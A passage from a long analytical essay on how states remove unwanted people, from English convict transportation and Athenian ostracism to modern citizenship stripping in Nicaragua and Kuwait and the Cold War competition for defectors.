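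Farmers elsewhere had less reason to keep their own labourers. In evidence reproduced on British History Online, a witness said in 1831 that the Midland counties could not get their harvest in without Irish and Welsh workers. Those workers went home afterwards, so no Midland parish had to feed them in winter.

Threshing machines were already reducing the need for workers outside the harvest, and labourers in East Anglia attacked them in 1816, 1822 and 1830. Threshing by hand had been winter work, so each machine left men on relief for longer, but farmers still needed them for the harvest in August. A machine that could also bring in the harvest would have removed the farmers' reason to oppose emigration.

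### Convicts in the colonies

The *Poor Relief Act 1662*, which sent paupers home to their parishes, also let magistrates send some of them overseas. With the approval of the Privy Council, the king's advisers, magistrates could ship "rogues", vagabonds and beggars to English plantations as servants for up to seven years. The power lasted only three years, but it gave penal transportation, the removal of offenders to a colony, a form that later became common, in which England removed people it did not want and colonists got several years of their work.

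In the eighteenth century merchants carried perhaps 50,000 convicts to America and sold their labour to colonists, which paid for much of the voyage. Some colonial assemblies tried to restrict the trade, but London overruled them. The trade ended only when the colonies became independent and could refuse the convicts.

Britain sent roughly 160,000 convicts to Australia between 1788 and 1868. Transportation could also remove people who had protested. Clarke describes how East Anglian courts in the 1840s sentenced arsonists, including an eleven-year-old boy, to fifteen years in Australia after unemployed labourers had turned their anger on farmers.

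The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that transportation was expensive, that it reformed few convicts, and that it deterred few criminals because people at home never saw the punishment. He was not a neutral judge, since he wanted the government to build a prison of his own design instead, but transportation was indeed expensive. The government had to pay to ship convicts across the world and to feed a new colony until it could support itself, whereas planters in America had been ready to buy the convicts' labour on arrival.

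Settlers valued convict labour while workers were scarce. As more free people arrived, many came to see convicts as a source of crime and a threat to wages. After long campaigns by colonists, Britain stopped sending convicts to New South Wales in 1840 and to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, in 1853. Each closure left Britain with fewer places to send people. Western Australia was so short of workers that it asked for convicts, and it received them from 1850 until 1868. Transportation ended partly because of colonial resistance and partly because Britain had by then built more prisons at home.

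French Guiana could not refuse in the same way, because France governed it from Paris. France sent convicts there from the 1850s until the 1930s. Convicts sentenced to eight years or more had to stay there for life after finishing their sentences, which kept them out of France whether or not the colony had any use for them.

On this record, a government can remove people on a large scale only if the destination wants their labour or cannot turn them away. The hypothesis would fail if an independent country regularly accepted, without payment or pressure, people whose work it did not want. West Germany may be close to a counterexample, since it admitted East German pensioners along with other East Germans, but it regarded them as its own citizens.

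### One-way bus tickets

American cities still give some homeless people one-way tickets out of town, officially so that they can live with family or friends elsewhere. The practice goes back more than thirty years. In 2017 the Guardian published an eighteen-month investigation of these schemes. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Bussed Out*, it was the first detailed analysis of them and covered around 34,240 journeys.

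The Stranger's *How Wealthy American Cities Are Busing Homeless People to Poorer Areas* (2017) reports that almost half of the trips in the data, which came from sixteen cities and counties, began in New York. This fits the hypothesis about payers, because New York, unusually, has a legal duty to shelter homeless people. But it is also by far the largest American city, so it would probably account for many of the trips anyway.

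Of the people who received tickets, 88 per cent went to places with lower incomes than the one they left. The receiving cities can't refuse them, because Americans may live where they like. But the figure alone doesn't show that rich cities are passing their costs to poor ones. Cities such as New York and San Francisco are richer than most of the country, so people leaving them to join relatives would usually go somewhere poorer even if the city didn't want to be rid of them. The Guardian concluded, in a passage quoted by Portland Mercury (2017), that the schemes aim to help people but also serve cities that want a cheap way to reduce their homeless populations.

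Much less is known about what happened to the travellers. Online Journalism Awards notes that cities call the tickets an "exit" from homelessness without compelling evidence, since nobody had assessed the long-term results. The number of journeys doesn't show how many people found a home. A city that wants only to reduce its own costs has little reason to find out, unless the travellers come back. San Francisco's scheme discourages people from coming back, though less formally than the law of 1834 did. One person who had used it told Democracy Now! (2017) that they were unsure about asking for another ticket because people are "not really supposed" to ask for more than one.

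## Legal records of banishment and citizenship stripping

American cities that give people bus tickets out of town mostly want to spend less on them. The citizens of ancient Athens could banish a man because they thought he had become too powerful, even if he cost them nothing and was one of their best generals.

### Ostracism in Athens

Every year the Athenian assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens met about two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with a name scratched on it. If at least 6,000 people voted, the man with the most votes had ten days to leave and had to stay away for ten years. (Some ancient writers thought it took 6,000 votes against one man.) Nobody had to accuse him of a crime, and he had no chance to defend himself. But he kept his property and citizenship, an arrangement that Brewminate's *Ostracism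 and exile in ancient Greece* describes as "exile light".

The mildness of ostracism makes more sense given what came before it. *Exile, ostracism, and democracy* (Forsdyke, 2005) shows that leading families in early Greek cities took power by driving out their rivals. In 508 BC an Athenian faction backed by Spartan soldiers expelled 700 households. Ostracism gave the decision to the citizens as a whole, who could expel only one man a year. On Forsdyke's account, it did more to limit exile than to spread it. She thinks it was mainly symbolic, which fits the small number of known victims, roughly a dozen in seventy years. A review of her book, also titled *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2006), accepts her argument that control over exile was central to the people's claim to rule.

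In 480 BC, during the Persian invasion, the Athenians recalled the men they had ostracised. Two of them, Aristides and Xanthippus, commanded Athenian forces the following year. The city took them back because it now needed commanders more than it feared ambitious ones, not because either man had made a threat.

Syracuse briefly had a similar procedure in which people voted with olive leaves, according to World History Encyclopedia, though archaeologists have found little trace of it. The ancient historian Diodorus says the city repealed the law because the ablest citizens were so afraid of banishment that they avoided politics. If he is right, the power to exile a few people also silenced many others who stayed.

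### Denationalization in the Soviet Union and Germany

Athenians who were ostracised kept their citizenship. In the twentieth century, governments began to strip whole categories of people of their nationality, a practice called denationalization.

In December 1921 the Soviet government took citizenship from people who had left after the revolution without its permission, and from others who had lived abroad for more than five years without obtaining Soviet papers. Perhaps a million refugees became stateless. The following year the government expelled more than a hundred scholars and writers by ship to Germany. In February 1974 the police arrested the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, and by the next day the government had taken his citizenship and expelled him to West Germany.

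In July 1933 the Nazi government passed its own law, which let officials cancel naturalizations granted since 1918, many of them to Jews from eastern Europe, and strip citizenship from Germans abroad whom they considered disloyal. The government could also seize the property of these Germans abroad, and it published their names in lists that eventually included about 39,000 people. A decree of November 1941 took both nationality and property from every German Jew living abroad, and it counted deportation as moving abroad. Once a deported family crossed the border, the treasury could therefore take their home without further proceedings.

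The 1933 lists mostly targeted critics whom the police could no longer reach. By 1941 the state was using nationality law to rob people it was about to murder. Political control explains the 1933 lists much better than it explains the later robbery.

### Arendt on losing a state

Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who fled Germany in 1933 and had no nationality for more than a decade, drew a general argument from these events in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Eighteenth-century declarations had proclaimed that people have rights simply because they are human, but in practice governments enforced rights for their own citizens. Someone who lost her citizenship therefore had only her human rights to rely on, and no government was responsible for enforcing them. Arendt concluded that people need a "right to have rights", meaning membership of a political community that will protect them.

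Hannah Arendt proposed testing whether someone has fallen outside the law by asking whether committing a crime would improve their position. The police could intern a stateless refugee or push her over a border without charge. If she stole something, she would at least get a trial and perhaps a lawyer.

Arendt also thought it mattered whether anyone needed the stateless. She argued that even slaves had kept some place in human society because their owners wanted their labour, but she wrote of the stateless that "nobody wants even to oppress them". Their position is very close to that of residents whose government gains nothing from them. But being needed protected people less than she implies. Slave owners killed and maimed people whose work they wanted, and Nazi Germany murdered Jews whom its own factories were using as forced labour.

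Her argument is also weaker where another country offers protection, because how much stateless people lose depends on where they end up. Spain has given citizenship to several Nicaraguans whose government stripped them of theirs, and courts in many countries now protect foreigners as well as citizens.

### What international law forbids

Several treaties restrict exile. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 bars states from arbitrarily denying anyone entry to "his own country". The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds Nicaragua, bans the expulsion of nationals outright. States also owe one another a duty to take back their nationals, because otherwise no country could deport a foreigner.

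A government can try to escape these duties by declaring that the person is no longer a national. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness is meant to prevent this. Members may not withdraw nationality from someone who would then have none, unless the person obtained it by fraud or, if the state reserved the power when it joined, was seriously disloyal. They may never withdraw nationality on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds. Britain and Nicaragua have joined the convention, but Kuwait and the United States have not.

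One member state can take another to the International Court of Justice. Reed Brody, an American jurist on a United Nations expert group on Nicaragua, says in an interview with Rivas (*Reed Brody*) that a ruling against the Nicaraguan government would have a "very significant impact". A ruling would not by itself reopen the border, and the government, which has already left several UN bodies, may ignore it.

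A government that wants to banish someone needs another country to accept them, and this often restrains it more than any treaty. In March 1938 Poland passed a law that let it withdraw citizenship from Poles who had lived abroad for more than five years. It mainly targeted Jews in Germany and Austria, whom the government did not want back. Germany saw that it would soon have nowhere to send them. In October it rounded up about 17,000 Polish Jews and forced them to the border, where Poland refused to let many go further. Thousands were stranded for months around the border town of Zbąszyń.

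This restraint disappears if the person is already abroad. A government can then strip her of citizenship by publishing a decree, and the country she is in has to decide what to do with her. This helps explain why governments have directed so many of these measures, from the Soviet decree of 1921 onwards, at people who had already left.

### Nicaragua

On 9 February 2023 Nicaragua's government, led by Daniel Ortega and his wife Rosario Murillo, flew 222 political prisoners to the United States, declared them traitors and stripped them of their nationality. Six days later it did the same to the nationality of 94 more critics. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) gives these figures and reports that 452 people had lost their nationality and property by September 2024. According to The Tico Times' *Nicaragua strips 135 ex detainees of citizenship* (2024), the government sent another 135 prisoners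 to Guatemala that month and then stripped them of their nationality, although a US envoy had asked Ortega not to.

The legal basis is a 2023 constitutional change that strips "traitors to the homeland" of their nationality. Global Voices' *Nicaragua's stateless people seek justice* (2025) reports that constitutional experts have widely questioned it. The change also conflicts directly with the 1961 convention because it makes people stateless on political grounds.

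Rolando Álvarez, a Catholic bishop and one of the prisoners, refused to board the plane in 2023, and the next day a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison. The government sent him to Rome in January 2024. By September 2025, only one of the 452 was still in the country, according to the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025).

The first of the four tests that separate exit from exile is who chose the departure, and the state chose it for both the 222 Nicaraguan prisoners and an ostracised Athenian. The prisoners were better placed on admission, because the United States had agreed to take them before they took off, while the Athenian had to find a city himself. He could return after ten years, but the prisoners lost that right along with their nationality. He also kept his property, so voters had no financial reason to ostracise him, whereas Nicaragua's government got the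 prisoners' houses.

The United States gave the 222 permission to stay for two years. Human Rights Watch found that US authorities had since detained at least seven of them, as well as a journalist who was among the 94. Five of these eight men still appeared to be in detention when the organization published its findings in October 2026. *Exiled in Guatemala, Stateless Nicaraguans Live in Misery* (Barrera, 2026) describes former prisoners stuck in Guatemala because the United States refused to resettle them.

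Many more Nicaraguans have lost the practical use of their nationality without any court order. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2025* reports that the UN experts recorded 318 bans on entering the country between 2018 and 2025. *El 97.5% de los trámites consulares de nicaragüenses en el exilio* (Largaespada, 2026) describes a study of exiles in five countries. It found that 97.5 per cent of the consular requests examined received no favourable answer, and that nearly half of the people consulted avoided consulates for fear of reprisals. The study's findings may not hold for Nicaraguans abroad whom the researchers did not reach. Refusing a passport takes a government almost no effort, and Brody points out that people refused one find it harder to get help because they can't prove they have no citizenship.

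Murillo has been fairly open about the motive. In November 2026 she said her government had recovered the right to keep away "bad energies" and "bad tongues" (Infobae, *La co-dictadora Rosario Murillo justifica la exclusión de opositores*, 2026). The government took the exiles' property, but there were only several hundred exiles, too few for savings on public services to have mattered.

### Kuwait

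Kuwait has withdrawn citizenship on a much larger scale. ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) reports that an independent group that reads the official gazette had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, about 4.6 per cent of all citizens. Counting the spouses, children and grandchildren who got their nationality through these people could bring the number affected to between 250,000 and 300,000. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 50,000 cases since September 2024. The decrees have continued, with 2,192 people named in June, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

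The government says it is correcting forgery and breaches of nationality law. It has been able to rewrite that law by decree since May 2024, when the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

One possible motive is money, because oil pays for Kuwaiti citizens' public jobs and benefits. If Kuwait divided its oil income equally among its citizens, removing 4.6 per cent of them would raise each remaining citizen's share by about 5 per cent. Removing 250,000 to 300,000 would raise it by 19 to 24 per cent.

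But the government has not behaved as if it mainly wanted to save money. The headline of Gulf News' *Decision awaits approval by country's Council of Ministers* says that women who lost their citizenship would keep their jobs and salaries. If officials apply that promise widely, much of the saving disappears. The government has also stripped citizenship from people the country might want to keep. They include a surgeon who had patented a technique for knee replacement, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. In October 2026 the government stripped 415 more people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, as The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports. Kuwait doesn't tax personal incomes, so it had little tax revenue to lose if he left, but he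 could take his capital elsewhere.

The choice of people fits a concern with ancestry much better than a concern with cost, which would lead a government to target large families and patients who are expensive to treat. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships* reports that 5,706 of the 5,838 withdrawals in one batch were from foreign women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* describes how officials can also use DNA tests to check whether people descend from the citizens they claim as parents.

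Politics explains some individual cases. The people who lost their citizenship in April 2026 included a former member of parliament, according to ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*. The Gulf Centre cites an interview in which the interior minister discussed naturalized citizens who criticise from abroad. The rulers are less likely to be trying to shape the electorate, as in the Curley effect, because parliament is dissolved and they have no election to win, though they could be preparing for a later one.

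Identity is probably the main motive, and money may help explain why other citizens put up with the campaign. Better evidence would come from following the people affected and recording which benefits they lost. A woman who loses her citizenship but keeps her job in Kuwait becomes a resident foreigner, not an exile. The government can later stop supporting her, or deport her if another country will accept her.

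### Britain and the United States

Britain's Home Secretary can withdraw citizenship under section 40 of the British Nationality Act 1981 if the person obtained it by fraud or if withdrawal would be "conducive to the public good". The House of Commons Library's *Deprivation of British citizenship and withdrawal of passports* counts at least 1,080 orders from 2010 to 2023, 858 for fraud and 222 for the public good. Almost half of the public-good orders came in 2017, when the Islamic State group was losing its territory and some of its British members might have wanted to come home. Ministers have used this power much less since then, and only once in 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *British Nationality*. Fraud orders have increased: UK-US Immigration Law Review's *Dual British-Russian national deprived of UK Nationality on "public good" grounds* (2026) gives a later count of 1,565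 orders of both kinds to the end of 2024, which implies nearly 500 fraud orders that year.

British law generally forbids the government from stripping someone's citizenship for the public good if that would make them stateless, so the power mainly affects people with a second nationality. Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 to join Islamic State. In 2019, while she was in a Syrian camp, the Home Secretary withdrew her citizenship on the grounds that she was also Bangladeshi through her parents. Britain had complied with its own rule on paper, but Bangladesh said it would not admit her, and no other country was willing to take her in.

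British courts can overturn an order stripping someone of citizenship on appeal, and the law then treats the person as having been British all along, according to EIN's account of a 2025 Supreme Court judgment. Exiles from Nicaragua have no such remedy there.

The American government has less power to take away citizenship. Since *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't take citizenship from someone who doesn't intend to give it up. The government can still ask a court to cancel a naturalization obtained illegally, or by hiding or misrepresenting something important. Denaturalization, as this is called, was common for much of the twentieth century. Courts then allowed it so rarely that fewer than 150 people lost their citizenship this way between 1967 and 2017, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *From Last Resort to Intimidating Enforcement Tool*.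 The government brought an average of 11 cases a year from 1990 to 2017.

The Trump administration wants many more denaturalization cases, and in December 2025 it reportedly told immigration offices to refer between 100 and 200 a month (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS reportedly set to escalate denaturalization case referrals*, 2025). It filed 40 suits between 21 August and 2 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Moves to Strip Citizenship from 40 Criminals*, 2026). NPR (2026) reviewed 34 earlier cases, 11 of which had ended in revocation, and judged them narrower than the administration's rhetoric. Even the 250 suits that officials hoped to file by the end of September (CBS News, *U.S. planning aggressive expansion of denaturalization push*) would involve about one in every 96,000 naturalized Americans, whereas about one in 22 Kuwaiti citizens has lost nationality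 directly.

An American court can denaturalize someone only if it finds something wrong with the original naturalization, so the government can't lawfully denaturalize a critic for what she said afterwards. But it can choose whose old paperwork to investigate. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s DOJ Is On A Denaturalization Crusade*, an opinion article, accuses the administration of doing this to Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of Congress. Officials had already searched her immigration records in 2019 without finding evidence of wrongdoing. A few such investigations could frighten many naturalized citizens into silence, even if the government lost every case.

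### Prison or exile

Many governments pay to keep opponents in prison, which is puzzling if they can get rid of those opponents by expelling them. Nicaragua both expels and imprisons opponents. A local human rights group counted at least 68 political prisoners there in September 2026.

Governments sometimes hold dissidents rather than expel them because no other country will take them, or because expulsion would reward dissent. East Germany encountered the second problem when people applying to leave began to stage opposition. Prisoners can also be exchanged, which a government cannot do with someone it has already exiled. In August 2024 Russia released the opposition politician Ilya Yashin in an exchange with Western countries. He protested that he had never agreed to leave and that his own government had expelled him illegally.

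Exiles can also come back. Iran's government expelled the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini in 1964. He spent most of the next fourteen years in Iraq, and supporters smuggled recordings of his sermons into Iran. When Iraq expelled him in 1978, he moved to a village near Paris and gave interviews to the international press. He returned to Tehran in February 1979 and was in power within two weeks. But Khomeini is a striking exception to Michel and colleagues' conclusion about opponents abroad, and rulers who remember him may overestimate the danger exiles pose.

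Most exiles have to work through other governments and foreign courts. Three of the women whom Nicaragua stripped of citizenship, now Spanish citizens, are trying to have its co-foreign minister investigated in Spain for alleged state terrorism, Infobae reports. In October 2026, members of the Organization of American States debated a resolution, backed by six countries, that asked Nicaragua to restore the nationality it had revoked, according to EFE's *HRW* (2026). Neither effort threatens Nicaragua's public revenue, but an investigation could make the minister less useful to his government by making it unsafe for him to travel to Spain.

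Nicaragua's government evidently still worries about the people it expelled, since it pays spies to follow them. UN experts found in March 2026 that it runs a network to identify and watch exiles, and they documented at least a dozen killings or attempted killings of critics abroad. A gunman killed one of these critics, the retired army major Roberto Samcam, in Costa Rica in June 2025.

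## Archives of the Cold War contest for defectors

The Soviet government disowned its emigrants in 1921, but by 1946 it wanted its missing citizens back. About 450,000 were still abroad, and it devoted huge resources to finding and returning them, according to Raleigh's (2024) review, *Erik R. Scott. Defectors*. Scott's book, the first global history of Soviet defection, draws on archives in Russia, Ukraine, Georgia, Britain and the United States.

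A Cold War defector was someone who left one side for the other without permission. Both sides treated defections as evidence of which system people preferred, so each had a reason to want defectors, even those who might never pay it much tax.

### What a defector was worth

American officials stated their aims for defectors in NSC 86/1, a secret 1951 policy. The Psychological Strategy Board's *A National Psychological Program with Respect to Escapees from the Soviet Orbit* (1953) quotes these aims. The main one was to strain the Soviet system by threatening the government's control of its population. Officials also wanted intelligence, propaganda material, and confusion inside Communist governments. They hoped to gain people with useful knowledge and deny them to the other side.

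In the surplus formula, all of this belongs in b, the value of a resident beyond her taxes. For a government with a rival, b also includes the harm that her departure does to the other side. A rocket engineer's defection would have this value even if she never worked again, because a Soviet laboratory would have lost her work.

The intelligence a defector brought could be very valuable, but only for a short time. In 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, landed a newly developed MiG-25 fighter at Hakodate in Japan. Once American engineers had taken it apart, there was little more to learn from the aircraft or the pilot. In April 1953 American commanders in Korea had offered $50,000 to any pilot who brought them a MiG-15, and another $50,000 to the first who did. A North Korean, No Kum-sok, landed one near Seoul that September and received $100,000. He said he had never heard of the offer, so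 the payment shows how much the Americans valued the aircraft but doesn't show that the reward attracted him.

Skilled workers were useful for longer. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956, Canada took in some 200 students from a forestry school in Sopron, along with many of their teachers. The University of British Columbia let the students finish their degrees together.

A defector's propaganda value depended on how many others had told the same story. Suppose a cook will cost his new country $10,000 more over his lifetime than he pays in tax. If broadcasting his story is worth $15,000 to the government, it gains by admitting him. The hundredth cook with the same story may be worth only $1,000, so the government would rather he stayed at home. If the first cook goes back, the other side can broadcast his story. In National Security Council minutes (1956), an official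 named William Jackson blamed the embarrassment of such returns on the Americans' habit of taking too much credit for the original defections.

A good story also needed a simple motive, which defectors often lacked. In the University of Kansas' *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023), Scott says that people read any active migration as a political choice, although the migrants' motives were often contradictory. American examiners were dismayed to find that few defectors had left for ideological reasons, and many told the examiners whatever they seemed to want to hear. Raleigh suspects that Scott separates political motives from other motives too sharply, because anger at how Soviet officials treated people may itself be political. The actual motive hardly mattered for propaganda, since a sailor who had left after a quarrel with his captain could still go on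 the radio as a man who had chosen freedom.

### A selective welcome

American law shut out many of the defectors that American policy was supposed to attract. Under the Internal Security Act of 1950, former members of Communist parties could not settle in the United States, which excluded most Soviet-bloc officials. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Soviet and Satellite Defectors* (1951) describes this problem in an appendix. An earlier law allowed up to 100 foreigners a year to settle for reasons of national security, but some officials thought the 1950 Act had repealed it.

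Another appendix lists the costs of moving, keeping and settling refugees, much like the sums English parish officers did for the poor. Shipping a refugee from Bremerhaven to New York cost $137.46. Keeping one in a European camp cost the International Refugee Organization $13.49 a month, with the host country supplying the housing and half the food. Settling a family on farmland cost $3,500 to $6,000 or more. Officials also doubted that enough countries would take the refugees. Australia was short of housing, and Latin American cities seemed to have all the workers they needed. Receiving countries would probably prefer Germans and Italians to East Europeans, whose exposure to communism made them suspect.

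The Psychological Strategy Board's *Psychological Operations Plan for Soviet Orbit Escapees Phase A* (1951) projected a caseload of 18,000 people for 1952. Two-thirds of them had escaped in earlier years and still had nowhere to go. The plan budgeted $7.2 million, or $400 each, and proposed to pay three-quarters of their fares so that other governments would give them priority. About 400 people a year were too old, too ill or too suspect for anyone to place. The planners wanted better camps mainly because the West could not attract more people until it had shown it was a desirable place to flee to.

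The resulting Escapee Program began in April 1952. Congress had also authorised the army to enlist 12,500 foreigners. About 4,000 escapees applied, but the army had accepted only 113 by the end of 1951. According to the Publishers Weekly review of Scott's book (Publishers Weekly's *Defectors*), most people the United States admitted as defectors had military or scientific backgrounds. Raleigh writes that officials also considered politics, race and class.

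Fear of infiltration explains some of this caution. Between 1955 and 1958, 7,810 people went back to the Soviet Union, and American officials suspected that some asylum seekers were Soviet agents. The Americans also secretly offered some escapees money to go home and spy, according to History News Network's *US Cold War Resettlement Program Used for Propaganda, Spying*.

The Yugoslav case helps to separate dislike of communism from rivalry with Moscow as motives for American help to escapees, because Yugoslavia was a Communist state that had broken with the Soviet Union in 1948. McCollum reports in *U.S. Assistance to Yugoslav Escapees* that nearly 2,000 Yugoslavs a month sought asylum in Italy and Austria in 1957. American policy at first limited help for them to about $1.2 million a year, or roughly $50 for each new arrival. This is only roughly comparable with the $400 budgeted in 1952,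 which covered ocean passages and a backlog of earlier escapees. The National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy on . . . Escapees and Refugees from Communist Areas*, adopted in March 1957, explains the limit by saying that help for Yugoslavs should reflect "the extent of U.S. interest in this group". It also barred officials from publicising the help.

Even Soviet defectors could be a burden to the governments that took them in. At the 1956 meeting, President Eisenhower asked why anyone would want to return to communism. Allen Dulles, head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), replied that many defectors were lonely and unstable, took to drink and became "a considerable nuisance". He still wanted more of them for the intelligence they brought.

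### Hungarians in 1956

About 200,000 people fled Hungary after the revolution failed, most of them to Austria. Other countries took in the great majority within months. The United States admitted about 38,000, mostly outside its normal immigration quotas, and Canada took almost as many.

The policy of March 1957 was much less generous to anyone who might follow them. Under it, the United States was to do nothing to encourage large numbers of people to leave Soviet-controlled countries other than the Soviet Union itself. The reasons were that the West could not resettle them all and that discontented people weakened Communist control more by staying than by leaving. During a mass exodus, American-controlled broadcasters were not to encourage flight or dwell on how well other countries treated refugees.

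American officials had therefore concluded, two decades before Hirschman's essay, that letting discontented people leave can weaken protest at home. East Germany acted on the same idea when it let its dissidents go. If both sides were right, an ordinary discontented Hungarian was more useful to the West staying in Hungary than emigrating to the United States.

### The war over Korean prisoners

The Korean War produced the contest's largest single propaganda prize. By early 1952 the two sides had settled most of the terms of an armistice but still disagreed over whether prisoners had to go home. The Geneva Convention required them to. Even according to the US Army's own history, which Korean War Online reproduces, letting prisoners choose conflicted with the convention.

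Chang's *The Hijacked War* uses American and Taiwanese archives and interviews with 84 former prisoners to trace what happened to Chinese prisoners of war. In April 1952 the Americans and their allies questioned about 19,000 of them, and more than 14,000 said they would violently resist going back. President Truman refused to force them. 7,110 prisoners returned to China, and 14,342 went to Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had fled after losing the Chinese civil war. Only two of the prisoners who went to Taiwan were Taiwanese. For decades Chiang's government used the group as proof that it was the rightful government of all China, and Allen Dulles privately called their release one of the greatest psychological victories over communism.

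The prisoners' choice was much less free than this suggests. American, Communist and Nationalist intelligence each estimated that about 3,000 committed anti-Communists controlled the other prisoners who refused to return. Some of those others had been threatened into joining anti-Communist activities, then feared punishment at home for it. The 14,000 are therefore poor evidence of what the prisoners wanted, though they are good evidence of what Taiwan and the United States wanted.

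Chang estimates that the dispute over repatriation prolonged the war by fifteen months. He calculates that nearly one American died for each prisoner who went to Taiwan, but he counts all 12,300 American deaths in the war's last two years, a longer period than the dispute. The Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice* gives 3,500 US Army soldiers killed during the dispute, or about one for every four prisoners who went to Taiwan. Far more Chinese and Koreans died in the last two years, including, by Chang's estimates, at least 90,000 Chinese soldiers and at least 140,000 North Korean civilians.

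These deaths do not show how many lives Washington would knowingly have sacrificed for a propaganda victory. Chang argues that American officials blundered into the dispute and that the screening results astonished them. Truman also presented his refusal as a matter of principle, and he may have meant it. But once Washington had announced the principle, it could not give way without being humiliated itself. The victory was also awkward at home. Eisenhower's draft armistice speech praised the enemy prisoners' right to choose their future, but he left those sentences out when he delivered it.

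### People who went the other way

The Communists also held 359 prisoners who refused to go home, 335 of them Korean, according to HistoryNet. The rest included a small group of Americans, most of whom moved to China, where the government could present them as men who had rejected capitalism. The Soviet Union set up a Committee for Return to the Homeland to win back its own defectors, and families wrote letters urging them to come home. Some defectors suspected the letters were fake.

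A much larger movement began in 1959, when North Korea offered homes and work to Koreans living in Japan. About 93,000 people had gone by 1984, including some Japanese wives and children. North Korea gained workers, and their choice to come gave it a propaganda victory over the South. Many of the migrants had been poor in Japan, and the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki has argued that Japanese officials encouraged them to leave partly to save on welfare. If so, the Japanese government was glad to lose people whom North Korea wanted. Many of the migrants found poverty in North Korea and could not return.

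Such cases were exceptions. Raleigh criticizes Scott for understating how one-sided defection was, and asks how many Americans who had not been involved in spying ever defected to the Soviet Union.

### East Germany's price for a prisoner

East Germany made money from people it did not want by selling political prisoners to West Germany. Fürstenau (2012) reports in *The price of freedom* that it released eight in October 1963 for 205,000 marks, or about 25,600 marks each. A blog, Walled in Berlin, dates the first trade to Christmas 1962, when 20 prisoners and some children went west in exchange for three truckloads of fertiliser. It puts the price at about 40,000 marks a prisoner in the early exchanges and more than 95,000 by 1989.

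The World's *During the Cold War, buying people from East Germany was common practice* (2014) counts about 33,700 prisoners bought between 1964 and 1989, and another 250,000 people, mostly their relatives. The Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* puts West Germany's total spending at 3.5 billion marks. That is about 104,000 marks per prisoner, more than the prices the blog reports, so some of the money presumably paid for the relatives. West Germany generally paid in goods. The BBC's *East Germany's trade in human beings* mentions coffee, copper and oil.

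Lawyers in the West submitted names, but East German officials decided which prisoners to sell, so they could keep a doctor and sell a dissident. Both governments kept the trade quiet, because East Germany did not want to look weak and West Germany did not want people to see it supporting a Communist state financially.

The payments freed thousands of people from prison, but they also weakened any reason East Germany had to treat its critics better, because an imprisoned dissident, otherwise an expense, could bring the government 95,000 marks. West German officials saw the danger. In 1986 a minister named Windelen confirmed that more than 2,500 prisoners had been released the year before in return for economic help, and said that he did not want to encourage East Germany to "stock up" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The totals can't show whether the payments had that effect. Researchers would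 need to check whether arrests rose after the price did, especially arrests of people with relatives in the West who might ask for their release.

### Concessions and border guards

The contest made Communist governments care a lot about losing people, and they responded mostly by posting guards. In 1951, American planners had thought that treating escapees better might bring more of them, but was equally likely to lead Communist governments to tighten repression. By the 1960s the Soviet Union was watching its border guards so closely that only a handful of people escaped each year. The rivalry even led the superpowers to cooperate against some escapes. After a father and son hijacked a Soviet airliner to Turkey in 1970, the two countries came to agree that states should treat hijackers as terrorists, whatever they were fleeing.

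In the mid-1950s, the Soviet government began to empty its labour camps and let workers change jobs. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, expected these reforms to persuade more defectors to return. But the reforms followed Stalin's death and affected a whole population that could not leave, so a few thousand defectors are unlikely to have caused them.

Jewish emigration is the best example of a Soviet concession. In August 1972 the government announced an education tax, which required graduates to repay the state for their studies before they could emigrate. For many, the tax equaled several years' wages. Such a tax can make a threat to leave useless. The 20-year-old in the earlier example had $285,000 in net payments ahead of her, so a government that could charge her that amount at the border would lose nothing when she left.

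In the United States, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. By the spring of 1973 the Soviet government had stopped collecting its emigration tax, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. The Jackson–Vanik amendment became law in January 1975. The Soviet government then rejected the trade agreement to which the amendment applied, and only about 13,000 Jews left that year. The number reached about 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984.

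The timing suggests that the threat of trade restrictions worked better than the restrictions themselves. Emigration later rose and fell with relations between the superpowers, although the law stayed the same. Either way, the Soviet leaders were responding to the loss of American trade, not to the loss of their engineers, just as East Germany relaxed its border in return for West German loans. They let people leave but did not treat Jews who stayed any better, and many people who applied to emigrate lost their jobs.

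### After the rivalry ended

If Western governments had wanted East Europeans only because of the Cold War, they should have become less welcoming after 1989, and in several countries they did. Austria, which had taken in about 180,000 Hungarians in 1956 and 1957, sent soldiers to the Hungarian border in September 1990 to stop illegal crossings, many of them by Romanians. Germany received about 438,000 asylum applications in 1992, nearly a quarter of them from Romanians. The next year it changed its constitution so that people who arrived through safe neighbouring countries, including Poland, could no longer claim asylum.

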